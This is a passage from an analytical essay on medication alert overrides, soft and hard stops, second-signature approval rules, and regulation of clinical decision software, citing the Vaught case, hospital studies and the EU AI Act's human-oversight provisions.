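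ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) adds that various nurses had taken almost two dozen drugs for Murphey on override in the days before her death. She had been admitted only on 24 December. The article fiercely defends Vaught, but its stance is less likely to have distorted this count than its opinions. At the time of the trial, Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied that its nurses used overrides widely, and Patient Safety Solutions notes that the federal inspection report does not settle the question.

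These overrides were common, but the feature was not meant for them. AORN's *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* gives the usual standard that staff should use an override only when even a short delay would put the patient at risk. A sedative before a planned scan does not meet that standard. A hospital that lets nurses override for everyday drugs has already abandoned it, regardless of which nurse later makes a fatal mistake.

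### Does an open override give authority or only blame?

The jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, which requires only that she should have been aware of a serious risk. It did not convict her of reckless homicide, which requires that she was aware of the risk and disregarded it. The override had given her very little authority in any useful sense, because she didn't know what she was deciding, but she was still held responsible.

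The hospital fared much better. A state investigator testified that the health department thought Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility" for the death. One of the department's lawyers said it did not discipline the hospital because the law allows discipline only for gross negligence. Vanderbilt settled with the family.

Overriding a warning also leaves clearer evidence than obeying it. When a nurse overrides a warning, the log can show who did it and when. If a nurse follows a wrong warning and withholds a drug the patient needed, the same log shows that the nurse did what the software advised. If the woman in Henderson had died of sepsis, the alert would have been the first piece of evidence against Hart.

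If staff expect prosecutors to treat an override as a sign of guilt, some will stop using it even when they should. Theresa Collins, a travelling nurse who followed the trial, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if it delayed care. We can't tell from one nurse's statement how many others changed their practice. But for careful nurses who did, fear made a soft stop work almost like a hard stop. That fear offers little protection against a nurse who doesn't realise she is taking a risk.

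An override gives clinicians real authority when they know which check they are skipping, have enough time to think about it, and trust the hospital to support them if a reasonable decision turns out badly. Without these conditions, the override mainly determines who will be named in an investigation.

### What American regulators expect clinicians to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software that counts as a medical device, but Congress exempted some of it in 2016. The FDA explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that is not legally binding. The agency replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The current version, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, made only a minor correction.

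Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

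The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, and how they developed and tested the algorithm, though it does not expect a doctor to retrace every calculation. Doctors should be able to tell whether the test patients resembled their own. The output should also show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and point out anything missing. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, similarly said in Scientific American that an alert should identify the signals that set it off.

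The FDA does not think such a review is realistic in an emergency. Software for critical, urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. The agency also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It therefore regulates a sepsis alarm like the one in Hart's case as a device, while notices about drug interactions and allergies can be exempt.

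Clinicians' freedom to reject advice is a weak safeguard if they have no time to review it. This is a problem for supporters of soft stops, who want clinicians to have the last word especially in emergencies. But examining a patient can be much quicker than reviewing an algorithm. Hart only needed to notice a catheter, which he could do without knowing how the alert worked.

Hard stops may not meet the condition about judgement, because software that refuses an order seems to direct the clinician's judgement rather than support it. Companies that sell absolute blocks therefore probably can't count on the exemption. That doesn't make the blocks illegal, but the FDA may have to review them first.

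### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about the power to override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs outside certification before sale. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

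Under these articles, a hospital could assign the oversight to a senior pharmacist instead of giving every clinician the last word, so a second-signature override looks compatible with the Act. An absolute hard stop based on an AI model is harder to reconcile with the Act, unless an overseer can still let the order through by another route. A plain dose limit is probably outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

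Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The European rule requires two people to agree before anyone acts on the software's output, whereas a second-signature override in a hospital requires two people to agree before anyone goes against it. If a rule like the European one had covered sepsis alerts, Hart's refusal would have been enough to delay the fluids until someone else had examined the woman.

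None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the Act's own list of high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, and to high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are on the Act's list, so the 2027 date should apply to them.

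The FDA guidance and Article 14 both concern how companies design software and how organisations use it. Neither would have determined whether Vaught was guilty, and neither protects a clinician whose override goes wrong.

### The reply: authority without attention protects nobody

People who favour blocking think the debate about authority is misplaced, because accidents happen when clinicians don't notice their errors. Vaught could have stopped at any point. She was talking to her trainee as she searched the cabinet, picked the first drug on the list, and read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without rechecking the name on the front. The doctor and the pharmacist in San Francisco could each have corrected the order for 38 tablets. All three had the authority to prevent an error but did not notice it. More authority would not have helped them, but a cabinet that refused to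 release vecuronium would have helped Vaught.

Vanderbilt accepted this reasoning for rocuronium, a neuromuscular blocker. After Murphey's death, the hospital took vecuronium, a similar drug that it could do without in an emergency, off the list of drugs that nurses could obtain on override. It kept rocuronium on the list, with a warning, because it judged that a delay in an emergency would be more dangerous than another mix-up.

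Supporters of soft stops can answer that hospitals have some control over how attentive people are. Needing the override even for a bag of fluids is likely to cause alert fatigue. Fixing the delays at the cabinets would have made overrides rarer and more noticeable, though a distracted nurse might still not have noticed.

A small change to the cabinets, requiring more letters in a drug search, has a better chance of stopping her. ISMP had already received reports from other hospitals of staff typing "VE" for Versed and taking vecuronium. In 2020, at least one manufacturer added an option to require five letters instead of two for a search on override. A nurse quoted in Daily Nurse found the longer search a "bigger hassle" but "inherently safer". A nurse who types the first five letters of Versed will not find vecuronium, however distracted she is, and an emergency team can still get any drug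 on the override list. The change does not prevent mix-ups between drugs whose names share their first five letters, such as hydrocodone and hydromorphone, two opioids of different strengths.

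## The case for requiring a second person's approval

Specialists will usually give penicillin to a pregnant woman with syphilis even if her record shows a life-threatening allergic reaction to it, because no other drug reliably protects the fetus. They give it in tiny, rising doses and monitor her closely. An absolute hard stop would block their order. A soft stop would allow it, but would also allow an order from a tired doctor who hadn't noticed the allergy. A second-signature override would send both orders to another clinician, who should approve the specialists' order and reject the tired doctor's.

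Doctors can still override the system under this design, but doing so takes minutes and requires an explanation to a colleague, whereas they can dismiss a warning in a second without giving anyone a reason. A doctor with a good reason will usually make the effort, while one who picked the wrong drug may notice the mistake when trying to explain it.

Clinicians who can clear a block themselves sometimes give false reasons. At Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, doctors could order a restricted urine test by choosing an accepted reason from a list. Healio (2025) reports that the infection prevention team found an average of 3.75 false reasons a month, such as a low white cell count in a patient whose count was normal. *Improving urine culture stewardship to reduce inappropriate CAUTI diagnoses* reports that 60% of the reasons given for such tests at another hospital did not match the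 doctors' own notes. The hospital began requiring a supervisor's approval in December 2025.

A second person may also know something the first does not. An allergist might recognise that a "penicillin allergy" from childhood was probably a viral rash, and a pharmacist might suggest an equally effective drug that doesn't carry the risk.

Each approval also records two names and a reason, which helps the hospital judge the rule. If approvers release nine in ten of the orders a rule holds, either the rule is too broad or they are signing without checking the orders.

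A second-signature override requires approval for only a few orders, so the request itself is a sign that something may be wrong. This limits what critics can conclude from the San Francisco overdose, which a pharmacist approved, because he had to approve every order on the children's service. How often approvers then find the error is a separate question.

### The Saudi allergy block

In *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative*, Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues (2024) describe how an error led to a second-signature rule at Saudi Arabia's Ministry of National Guard Health Affairs, which runs five medical cities. The prescriber, the pharmacist and the nurse had all bypassed a drug allergy alert, and the patient was harmed.

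Allergy alerts are so common that clinicians override nearly all of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 alerts in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of those about milder ones. Many of these overrides may have been right, but the alerts about life-threatening reactions clearly did not stand out.

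The Saudi hospitals set up a task force of six experts to separate the dangerous alerts from the rest. It listed 29 terms that suggest a severe reaction, including anaphylaxis, throat tightness, cardiac arrest and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. The software blocks a doctor's order for a drug if the patient's record links that same drug to at least one of these terms. The doctor can cancel the order or send it to another prescriber, who approves or rejects it. If the second prescriber approves, the software also orders an anaphylaxis kit in case the patient reacts.

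The task force debated whether the block should cover related drugs, and voted to limit it to exact ingredient matches. Doctors now consider many cephalosporin antibiotics safe even for patients with a history of anaphylaxis to penicillin. Opioids often cause reactions that look like allergy but come from a direct release of histamine, and a slower infusion or smaller dose can prevent them. A block on every related drug would have produced many false alarms and pushed doctors towards worse treatments, such as opioids for patients who could have taken a different anti-inflammatory.

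Under this restriction, a patient who nearly died after amoxicillin could be given ampicillin, a very similar penicillin, with only the ordinary pop-up to prevent it. The list of symptoms includes palpitations, chest pain and fainting, which have many causes besides allergy, so some patients will need a second signature for a drug that is safe for them.

Among the listed reactions, the kit's adrenaline can reverse anaphylaxis within minutes but does nothing for Stevens–Johnson syndrome, which usually appears days or weeks after the first dose. Doctors almost never have a good reason to give the same drug again after Stevens–Johnson syndrome, so an absolute hard stop may be better in those cases.

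The upgraded system finished its pilot phase in 2023. Abu Esba and colleagues planned to monitor it for two years because severe allergic reactions are rare. The hospitals' rate of anaphylaxis from antimicrobial drugs was 18.6 cases per 100,000 exposures. The team intended to count the alerts, cancellations, approvals and rejections, and to have a clinical pharmacist and an allergist judge whether each decision was right. They promised to publish the results, but none seem to be available as of early December 2026. The design is careful, but there is no public evidence that the system has prevented a reaction or avoided delaying treatment.

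The main reason to expect a second prescriber to do better than the three people who failed is that the second prescriber gets a request from a colleague about one patient and one severe reaction. The other three saw the warning as one more pop-up in a stream of them.

### Henry Ford's block on urine cultures

Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in the Detroit area, used a second signature to restrict urine cultures, which show whether bacteria grow in a patient's urine. Bacteria often live harmlessly in the bladder of a patient with a urinary catheter, so a positive result can lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics for an infection that isn't there.

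*Changing the culture of urine culturing* (Suleyman, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from five hospitals after the block on urine cultures began in March 2021. The block took effect 24 hours after admission for patients who had had a catheter for more than a day, and lasted until four days after the catheter was removed. Only the medical director of infection prevention could lift the block, after reviewing the case, according to *EMR 'hard stop' reduces CAUTI rates*, a notice from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Clinicians who asked also received immediate advice on when a culture is useful.

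The rate of catheter-associated urinary tract infections fell by 86%, from 0.523 to 0.071 per 1,000 patient-days, between 2019–2020 and the period from April 2021 to December 2024. Urine culture orders fell by 59%, from 191.3 to 77.5 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

Over those 45 months, clinicians at the five hospitals made only 67 requests to lift the block, about three every two months. Reviewers refused 65 of them, so the second-signature override worked almost like a hard stop. Most of the drop in cultures occurred without anyone requesting an exception, probably because doctors gave up when they saw the block or had already learned not to order the test. Supporters hope for this reluctance when a test is useless, but it could be dangerous if the block applied to a drug that some patients urgently need.

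Softer measures have also reduced testing, though by less. CIDRAP's *Low effort intervention may help cut unnecessary urine cultures* describes a large American hospital system where urine cultures fell by more than 20% when the software only prompted doctors to reconsider. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the gap between 20% and 59% does not measure the effect of the second signature alone.

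### Did infections fall, or only the tests that define them?

Refusing a urine culture can change whether a patient counts as infected, even though it has no effect on the bacteria in the catheter. Torres, Lyden and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping the urine culture* that the official American definition of a catheter-associated urinary infection requires only a catheter, a fever and a positive culture. A patient with a catheter may have a fever from pneumonia and harmless bacteria in the urine. The hospital may have to report a urinary infection for that patient, but only if a doctor orders a culture.

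Recorded infections at Henry Ford's hospitals fell by a larger proportion than cultures did. If both had fallen by the same proportion, the infection rate would have been about 0.21 per 1,000 patient-days, three times the recorded rate. The block could have produced this difference without preventing any infections, because it applied only to cultures ordered after the first 24 hours. A positive result before then generally doesn't count as a hospital-acquired infection, so the block reduced testing only in the period when a positive result would count.

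Catheter use, adjusted for the kind of patients the hospitals treat, fell by only 5%, so it cannot explain much of the change. Better catheter care may have prevented some infections. The comparison period also included 2020, when American hospitals reported 36% more of these infections than in 2019, according to figures that Torres and colleagues cite. Part of the later fall could therefore be a return to normal after the first year of the pandemic.

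Most of the 86% drop is probably a drop in diagnoses. That could be good for patients, since a false diagnosis exposes them to unnecessary antibiotics and may distract doctors from the real cause of a fever. But it would be bad for patients if some of the missing diagnoses would have been correct.

Where reviewers had judged a culture unnecessary, Suleyman and colleagues checked for kidney or bloodstream infection within three days and for readmission with sepsis within 30. They report no adverse outcomes among the 65 refusals, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as one in 22. Because the study covered only refused requests, it provides little evidence about the patients of doctors who never made a request, a much larger group.

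In *Impact of diagnostic stewardship on catheter-associated urinary tract infections and patient outcomes*, Sansom, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) followed a larger sample at the hospital in Chicago, 314 patients whose doctors dropped the urine culture after a software prompt. Two later had a culture that changed their treatment, and two had a bloodstream infection that may have started in the urine. None had a delay in effective treatment. Cultures fell by about half. Recorded infections fell from 1.203 to 0.75 per 1,000 catheter-days, but that drop could be due to chance.

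These results suggest that hospitals can safely avoid many urine cultures. They don't show that doing so requires a second signature, because the Chicago doctors cleared the check themselves, sometimes by giving false reasons.

The approver at Henry Ford, a director of infection prevention, is an expert on the question but also answers for an infection rate that rises when doctors order more cultures. The US government has penalised hospitals with high rates since 2008. The CDC, the American public health agency, has warned hospitals not to discourage testing of patients with symptoms to avoid reportable infections. It had heard of such cases but found no evidence of a widespread problem, and nothing suggests that Henry Ford did this. Even so, a hospital should preferably choose an approver whose own results don't depend on the decision.

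### Two-person rules for chemotherapy and blood

Medicine required two people for some treatments long before it had order entry systems. American professional standards for chemotherapy call for a second qualified person to verify each order before the pharmacy prepares the drug. This person recalculates the dose and confirms the day in the treatment cycle. Two people then check the drug, the dose and the pump settings before the patient receives it.

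For blood transfusions, two staff members usually compare the label on the bag with the patient's wristband, because the wrong blood group can kill. American accreditation rules have also allowed one person to do this with a barcode scanner. A scanner can replace the second person because the task is to match two labels, but it could not be used to decide whether a patient with a severe allergy should have penicillin.

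Both rules cover every dose or every bag, so staff do many checks that find nothing and can easily come to treat them as a formality. A second-signature override covers only orders that the software has already flagged, so each request is more likely to matter, as long as the software is reasonably accurate.

Chemotherapy review is the closer model for approving drug orders, because the second person checks the treatment plan as well as the label. But oncologists usually plan treatment days ahead and follow published protocols, so the second person has time to review the plan and a standard to check it against. A doctor in an emergency department often has no such time or standard.

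Under well-established transfusion practice, a patient who is bleeding to death can receive group O red cells before the laboratory has finished matching blood. US federal rules require the requesting doctor to sign for this, but allow the signature to come after the blood has left the blood bank.

### Who signs, and what they see

Hospitals have chosen very different approvers.

| Approver | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
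|---|---|---|---|
| Another prescriber | Saudi allergy block | Often on duty nearby | May know no more than the first |
| Pharmacist | Daily methotrexate | Knows drugs and doses | May not know the patient, and some hospitals have none at night |
| Specialist | Urine cultures in Nebraska | Knows the disease | Few people to ask |
| Senior director | Urine cultures at Henry Ford | Can refuse anyone | Hard to approach, and may have a stake in the answer |

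The best approver depends on why the order might be wrong. If the most likely cause is a slip, such as a tenfold dose, any competent colleague who takes a fresh look will do. If the order is deliberate and the question is whether the patient is a true exception, the approver needs to know more than the person asking. The Nebraska hospital studied by Torres and colleagues chose specialists for this reason. Its software used symptoms and a urine test to determine whether to run a culture, and doctors who disagreed could page an infectious disease physician. The software automatically allowed cultures for some patients, including those who were pregnant or had a transplanted kidney, so the specialists handled only unforeseen exceptions.

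A junior doctor may find it hard to refuse when a consultant asks them to co-sign. If the person asking can choose the approver, staff will soon learn which colleagues always agree. Software can avoid both problems by sending the request to whoever is on duty in the approving role.

The approver also needs to see the patient's details before the proposed rate. Suppose the doctor who typed 50 units of insulin an hour instead of 5 has to get approval. If the screen shows "50 units an hour, approve?", a busy colleague may sign. If the colleague first sees the patient's details and has to enter the rate they would order, the two rates will probably differ. For the poisoned patient, both doctors would choose 50. Entering a rate takes longer than clicking "approve", but it makes the check independent.

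For an allergy, the useful facts are what the reaction was, how soon after the dose it began, and which related drugs the patient has taken safely since. The Saudi records have fields for all three. An approver who sees only "severe penicillin allergy" can do little except reject the order or trust the person who wrote it.

### Deadlines, nights and emergencies

Second signatures are practical only for narrow rules like the Saudi one, because every request takes up a colleague's time. The hypothetical checker described earlier flagged 684 of 10,000 orders. If each approval took five minutes, approving them all would take 57 hours. A rule that flagged only 20 orders would take less than two hours.

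Hospitals also have to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If the order waits indefinitely, the patient goes without the drug. If the software releases it after ten minutes, the block is only a delay, and people can approve the order by doing nothing. A better arrangement passes the request to a second and then a third person, with a deadline based on how urgent the order is, since a urine culture can often wait an hour and an antibiotic for septic shock cannot.

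Second approval is hardest to get at night, when a small hospital may have one doctor and no pharmacist in the building. The hospital then needs an approver who can open the patient's record remotely. A phone call alone tends to produce a primed check, because the approver hears only what the caller chooses to mention. Abu Esba and colleagues set no deadline for the second prescriber and describe no night cover or emergency route. Any hospital copying their system would have to add these.

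An emergency override lets one clinician release the order immediately and explain afterwards, much as doctors do when they order unmatched blood. The clinician presses a clearly marked button, and the software releases only the first dose and immediately notifies a reviewer. Further doses need the usual second signature. The override must be quick to use because a doctor treating a cardiac arrest has no time to write a justification.

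Such an exit turns the block back into a soft stop for anyone willing to call the situation an emergency. The false reasons in Chicago and the routine cabinet overrides at Vanderbilt suggest that some people will. The later review provides the protection, so somebody has to read every case within a day or two, at least while there are few of them. If one ward uses the exit far more than the others, the reviewer should first check whether its approvers are answering. Managers also need to accept honest uses that turn out to be unnecessary, or clinicians will hesitate when a patient needs the drug.

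### When AI drafts the order

Recent proposals apply the same idea to orders that an AI system drafts. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) describes software that recommends changes to high-risk drugs but cannot order them. The software sends nothing to the pharmacy until a licensed clinician has examined the patient data and the system's reasoning and approved the change in writing. For drugs with a narrow margin between an effective dose and a toxic one, a second clinician must independently review the change and co-sign.

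Like the EU's rule on biometric matches, this requires two people to agree before anyone acts on the software's output. But the second review may be less independent if both clinicians start from the AI system's recommendation and explanation, because these shape what both expect to find. To keep the check independent, the second clinician could review the patient's data and enter a dose before seeing the draft.

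In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose using software for the second check instead of another person. Fixed rules check each action that an AI system suggests, and high-risk orders remain drafts until one authorised clinician signs them. Fatigue does not affect the software, but the software can only apply the rules people have given it.

Neither paper reports a trial in live care. Kang and colleagues offer their drug example as an illustration. Wu and colleagues tested their checks on past patients' records, using plans for discharge to nursing facilities instead of drug orders. They inserted 500 errors, and the checks caught 87.4%. No plan in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the results cannot show how smoothly the system would handle a correct plan. A trial at Duke University's hospitals is still at the planning stage.

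ClinGuard also authorises nothing when it cannot verify its own rules or write to its log. This prevents unchecked actions, but a software failure at night could hold up every order that depends on ClinGuard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need a contingency plan. For urgent drugs, that plan would have to include a way for clinicians to write the order themselves.

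## When clinicians override warnings, how often are they right?

Supporters of soft stops trust clinicians to know when a warning is wrong. Hospital logs can help test that trust, but people often wrongly rely on the override rate, the share of warnings that clinicians override. It doesn't measure how many of those decisions were mistakes, which someone has to judge by reviewing the patients' records. If clinicians override 90 of 100 warnings and 85 of those 90 were false alarms, the override rate looks alarming even though most of the overrides were right.

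Clinicians also override for reasons other than disagreement. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes five kinds of override. A clinician may know something about the patient that the software doesn't, disagree about the same facts, have no time, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill to do what the software recommends. In the paper's example of the last kind, a nurse practitioner refers a patient to a cardiologist because he has never started a patient on the recommended heart drug. Accepting advice doesn't show that a clinician thought about it, since some clinicians accept nearly everything.

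Even the override rate depends on how researchers count overrides. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, many doctors who changed an order after an alert later prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. If they had counted only the first click, the alert would have appeared successful.

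### Allergy warnings and interaction warnings

*A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and colleagues, 2016) examined 158,023 alerts from a Harvard teaching hospital and 36 primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians overrode 81% of them. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 250 overrides and judged more than 96% appropriate. The most common reason clinicians gave was that the patient had taken the drug before without an allergic reaction.

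A small error rate can still mean many errors. Clinicians overrode 128,157 allergy alerts over the three years. If 4% of those overrides were wrong, clinicians made about 5,100 errors, or nearly five a day.

Clinicians did worse with warnings about drug interactions. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 Harvard-affiliated primary care practices over the same period. Prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 338 of 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate.

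The researchers took those 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, eight from each, so typical prescribers may have done better. But the hospitals had spent years removing poor drug interaction alerts, so the remaining warnings were more likely to be worth following, and it is harder to blame the overrides on bad software.

Many overrides were appropriate only if the prescriber then did something, such as ordering a blood test. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 of those cases. Across all the appropriate overrides, prescribers carried out the intended action in 63%. Only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were therefore both appropriate and followed by the intended action.

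### Why the figures range so widely

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The ranges in the table below come from the individual results that the review lists and differ slightly from those in its abstract.

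| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 14–57% |

Clinicians are often right to override allergy alerts because allergy lists contain many doubtful entries. If a patient once felt sick after codeine, somebody may have recorded an allergy, and the software will then warn about other opioids too. Duplicate-drug alerts often appear when a doctor is deliberately switching a patient from one drug to another. Alerts about older patients more often concern a real risk for which a safer drug exists, so overriding them is harder to justify.

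These percentages depend on the alerts as much as on the clinicians. In intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers judged 27% of kidney alert overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. The doctors are unlikely to have improved that much. The hospital had replaced its own carefully adjusted software with a commercial product, which added many unimportant alerts about potassium and magnesium that doctors rightly overrode.

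The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. Two studies of the same intensive care units, over largely the same months, found that 44% and 89% of dose-alert overrides were appropriate. The lower figure is based on only 41 overrides, more than half of them for the sedative lorazepam. The higher figure comes from Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), who reviewed 1,418 overrides in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* and judged all 70 involving lorazepam appropriate. The two sets of reviewers must have applied different standards.

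In the primary care study, the reviewers classed certain drug combinations as inappropriate for any patient. One was sildenafil (for erection problems) with tamsulosin (for an enlarged prostate), which together can lower blood pressure sharply. Many doctors prescribe both and start with a low dose. If another panel had accepted the 25 overrides for this pair, the share of overrides judged appropriate would have been 73% instead of 68%.

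Reviewers within a study usually agree. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But two pharmacists using the same written criteria will tend to agree even if the criteria are too strict. Reviewers also work from the record, so they will not count a good reason that the clinician saw at the bedside but never wrote down.

Reviewers also can't tell whether the clinician read the warning. If a doctor clicks through without looking and the order happens to be right, reviewers will call the override appropriate. A high rate of appropriate overrides therefore shows that most of the orders were sound, but not that clinicians would have noticed a bad one.

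### How often wrong overrides harm patients

Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study that followed patients after the override. Among patients who received the drug, there were 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Most of the events were changes on a heart tracing or altered mental states, and nearly all could have had a cause other than the drug. Part of the gap also arises because reviewers are more likely to judge an override inappropriate when the patient was already at high risk. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. That study identified seven adverse drug events, which were also more likely after inappropriate overrides.

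Wong and colleagues looked at overrides involving high doses. Reviewers judged 159 of the 1,418 overrides inappropriate, but patients received the drug in only 20 of those cases. In the others, a pharmacist or nurse may have intervened, or the prescriber may have reconsidered. One of the 20 patients was harmed, a rate of 5 per 100, compared with 1.3 per 100 after appropriate overrides. The researchers reported this difference as statistically significant, but one case is weak evidence. Even if inappropriate overrides were no more dangerous than appropriate ones, the chance of at least one injury among 20 patients would be about one in four.

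The other ten injuries followed overrides that the reviewers had approved. Several involved drugs the patients already took at home. Stopping every inappropriate order would have prevented at most one of the 11 injuries.

Fifteen of the overrides, about 1%, were apparent entry errors, such as an extra zero or a total dose entered as a dose per kilogram. Advocates of hard stops most want to catch these errors, and the prescribers would presumably have welcomed a block.

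Insulin by infusion had the most overridden alerts, with 262, and reviewers judged every override appropriate. Over about eight months, a hard stop at the software's usual maximum would have blocked all of these correct orders and caught no wrong ones. But a doctor in one of these units who typed 50 units an hour instead of 5 would see the same kind of alert that she and her colleagues had correctly dismissed many times.

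### How alert fatigue arises

Researchers have two main explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so many alerts that they can't sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. The remedy for overload is fewer alerts, while changing an alert's appearance might reduce desensitisation.

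*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. The researchers also followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in response.

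The study could show less about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. Its measure of workload was also crude, since yearly totals don't show how rushed a clinician was during a particular visit.

Other studies did find that doctors responded to alerts less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a large hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose most among doctors who received the most alerts.

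Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure habit directly. They studied a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore, which asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. They gave each doctor a habit score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

*new score = old score + α × (action − old score)*

The action is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.1, one dismissal raises the score from 0 to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81% higher, depending on α.

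The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is too little time to read the text. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their sixtieth. Senior specialists were about as quick as interns.

Dismissing an alert quickly isn't necessarily careless, though. This one reappeared whenever a doctor opened the record until somebody answered it, and it fired more than 30 times per patient on average. A doctor who had already decided that the catheter should stay had no reason to read the text again. But the habit of dismissing it quickly may carry over to alerts that do need reading.

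Override rates also depend on timing. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), observers watched prescribers on three heart wards in London. Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times. The difference was greatest for an alert that required a blood clot risk assessment, which staff normally did in the afternoon. During the round, a senior doctor made the decisions while a junior typed, so the person who saw the alert often wasn't the one deciding. Only 119 alerts appeared during the study, but interviews supported this explanation.

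One doctor described clicking "without sometimes looking" when entering many drugs. The doctor had sometimes forgotten to select the override button, and as a result a patient's potassium was never prescribed. A soft stop can therefore block a treatment by accident.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a record, because they had opened it to do something else. One person said they had no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them.

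### False alarms and malfunctioning alerts

Recent work suggests that hospitals could remove many alerts at little risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that only 9.7% of the allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023 concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, and opioids accounted for more than half of all alerts. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. The paper suggests that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

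The lower figure, 52%, is more reliable because it covers only patients who had received the drug again after the allergy was recorded. The remaining 18% had received it only before then, and for some of them that dose may have caused the reaction. Even for the 52%, the researchers inferred from the records that the patients had tolerated the drug, without checking each chart for a reaction.

The same data give reason to doubt that clinicians were weighing each case. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Clinicians who were using the patient's history should have overridden fewer alerts in the second group. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason from the list.

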